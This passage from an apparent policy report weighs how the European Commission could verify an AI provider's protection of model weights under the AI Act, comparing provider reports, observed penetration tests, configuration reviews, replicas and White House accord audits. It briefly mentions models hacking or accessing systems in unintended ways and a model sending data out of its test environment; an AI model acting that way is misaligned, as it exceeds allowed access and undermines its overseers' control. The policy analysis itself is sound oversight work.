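| Reports of the provider's own tests | What earlier testers found within their scope | The provider chose the scope and perhaps which reports to share | A request for information under Article 91 |
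| A test that the provider commissions and the Commission observes | Whether this team could get in and how the defenders reacted | The provider hires the team and negotiates the scope | The provider's agreement |
| A configuration review by an independent expert | Who can open the weights and which protections are switched on | Unknown software flaws and the defenders' reactions | An access decision, plus the wide reading of infrastructure access |
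| A test on a replica | Whether the copied software and settings withstand an attack | Anything the replica leaves out | Mainly the provider's agreement |
| A report by a White House accord auditor | Whether the company's controls on its models work | Probably the protection of weights | A request for information under Article 91 |

A provider's own reports are easiest to believe when they contain bad news. If Larkfield's testers wrote that they had opened the weight files, the Commission would have little reason to doubt them. A clean report is less convincing, because Larkfield may have commissioned three tests and sent only the best one. The Commission should ask for every report from the past two years, along with the contracts that set the scope and proof of any repairs.

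It should also check which attackers the provider planned to defend against. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a security standard under which Anthropic would assess whether it was "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" to steal weights. The standard covered attackers including criminal groups and Anthropic's own employees, but it covered state programmes only if they used broad, non-targeted techniques. Meeting it would not show that Anthropic could stop a state that specifically targeted the company.

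Redactions are another problem, since providers have good reasons to hide details that would help a thief. Participants in the European Commission's January workshop may discuss whether reports by embedded evaluators, who work inside a provider, should indicate what was redacted and whether that affects the conclusions. Larkfield could include the same information in its security reports.

An observed test avoids some of these problems. The Commission's observers could check that Larkfield had not warned its defenders, and see both failed and successful attempts. Larkfield and the Commission could adapt BSA's idea of jointly agreed tests to security. Larkfield would also authorise the attack, as banks do under DORA. Article 92 does not clearly let the Commission order such a test, but Larkfield might offer one to avoid a dispute over something more intrusive.

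A configuration review could test the former employee's allegation better than a penetration test, because it covers every account instead of the few that a tester tries. If the review would reveal 90% of forgotten accounts, a clean result would lower a 50% suspicion that one exists to about 9%. That figure applies only to forgotten accounts. The reviewer could still miss an unknown software flaw, and would not learn whether anyone at Larkfield responds to an alarm at night.

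A replica lets testers use methods that would be too dangerous on live systems, such as crashing it repeatedly or corrupting its files. But the replica is useful only if it includes the original's mistakes. If Larkfield builds it from the current staff list, the contractor's account will be missing and the replica will be more secure than the real store. An independent expert would have to compare the two before testing. Article 92 also gives access to an existing model, and does not clearly oblige a provider to build a copy of its storage system for testers to attack.

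None of these alternatives fully solves the problem of results going out of date. Embedded evaluators might help, because they could watch how a provider's systems change. The Commission's workshop will consider whether their access should be continuous, periodic or for a fixed term.

### The auditors under the White House accord

Separately from the AI Act, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This commitment implements the accord on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI, which the companies signed at the White House in September.

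The auditors' published remit does not appear to cover how companies protect model weights. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the accord's main terms, which require an auditor to assess whether a company's "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". Those controls concern what models can do and how they behave in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They must also keep models from hacking or accessing systems in unintended ways. Here "cybersecurity" seems to mean the risk that a model carries out or assists an attack. The quoted terms do not mention weight storage or staff accounts.

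An auditor who found that a model could freely send data out of its test environment might also have found a gap that a thief could use. But an auditor could do everything the accord requires without asking who can copy the weights.

The audits may also be slow to produce useful evidence. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum standards for their internal controls in place, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. The auditors are to report to a committee of each company's board, and the published terms give the European Commission no right to see the results.

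If one of the companies falls under the AI Act's cybersecurity duty, the Commission could still request its audit report under Article 91, to the extent it needs the report to assess compliance. The report would be much more useful if the company had also hired the auditor to examine its weight storage, which the accord allows but does not require.
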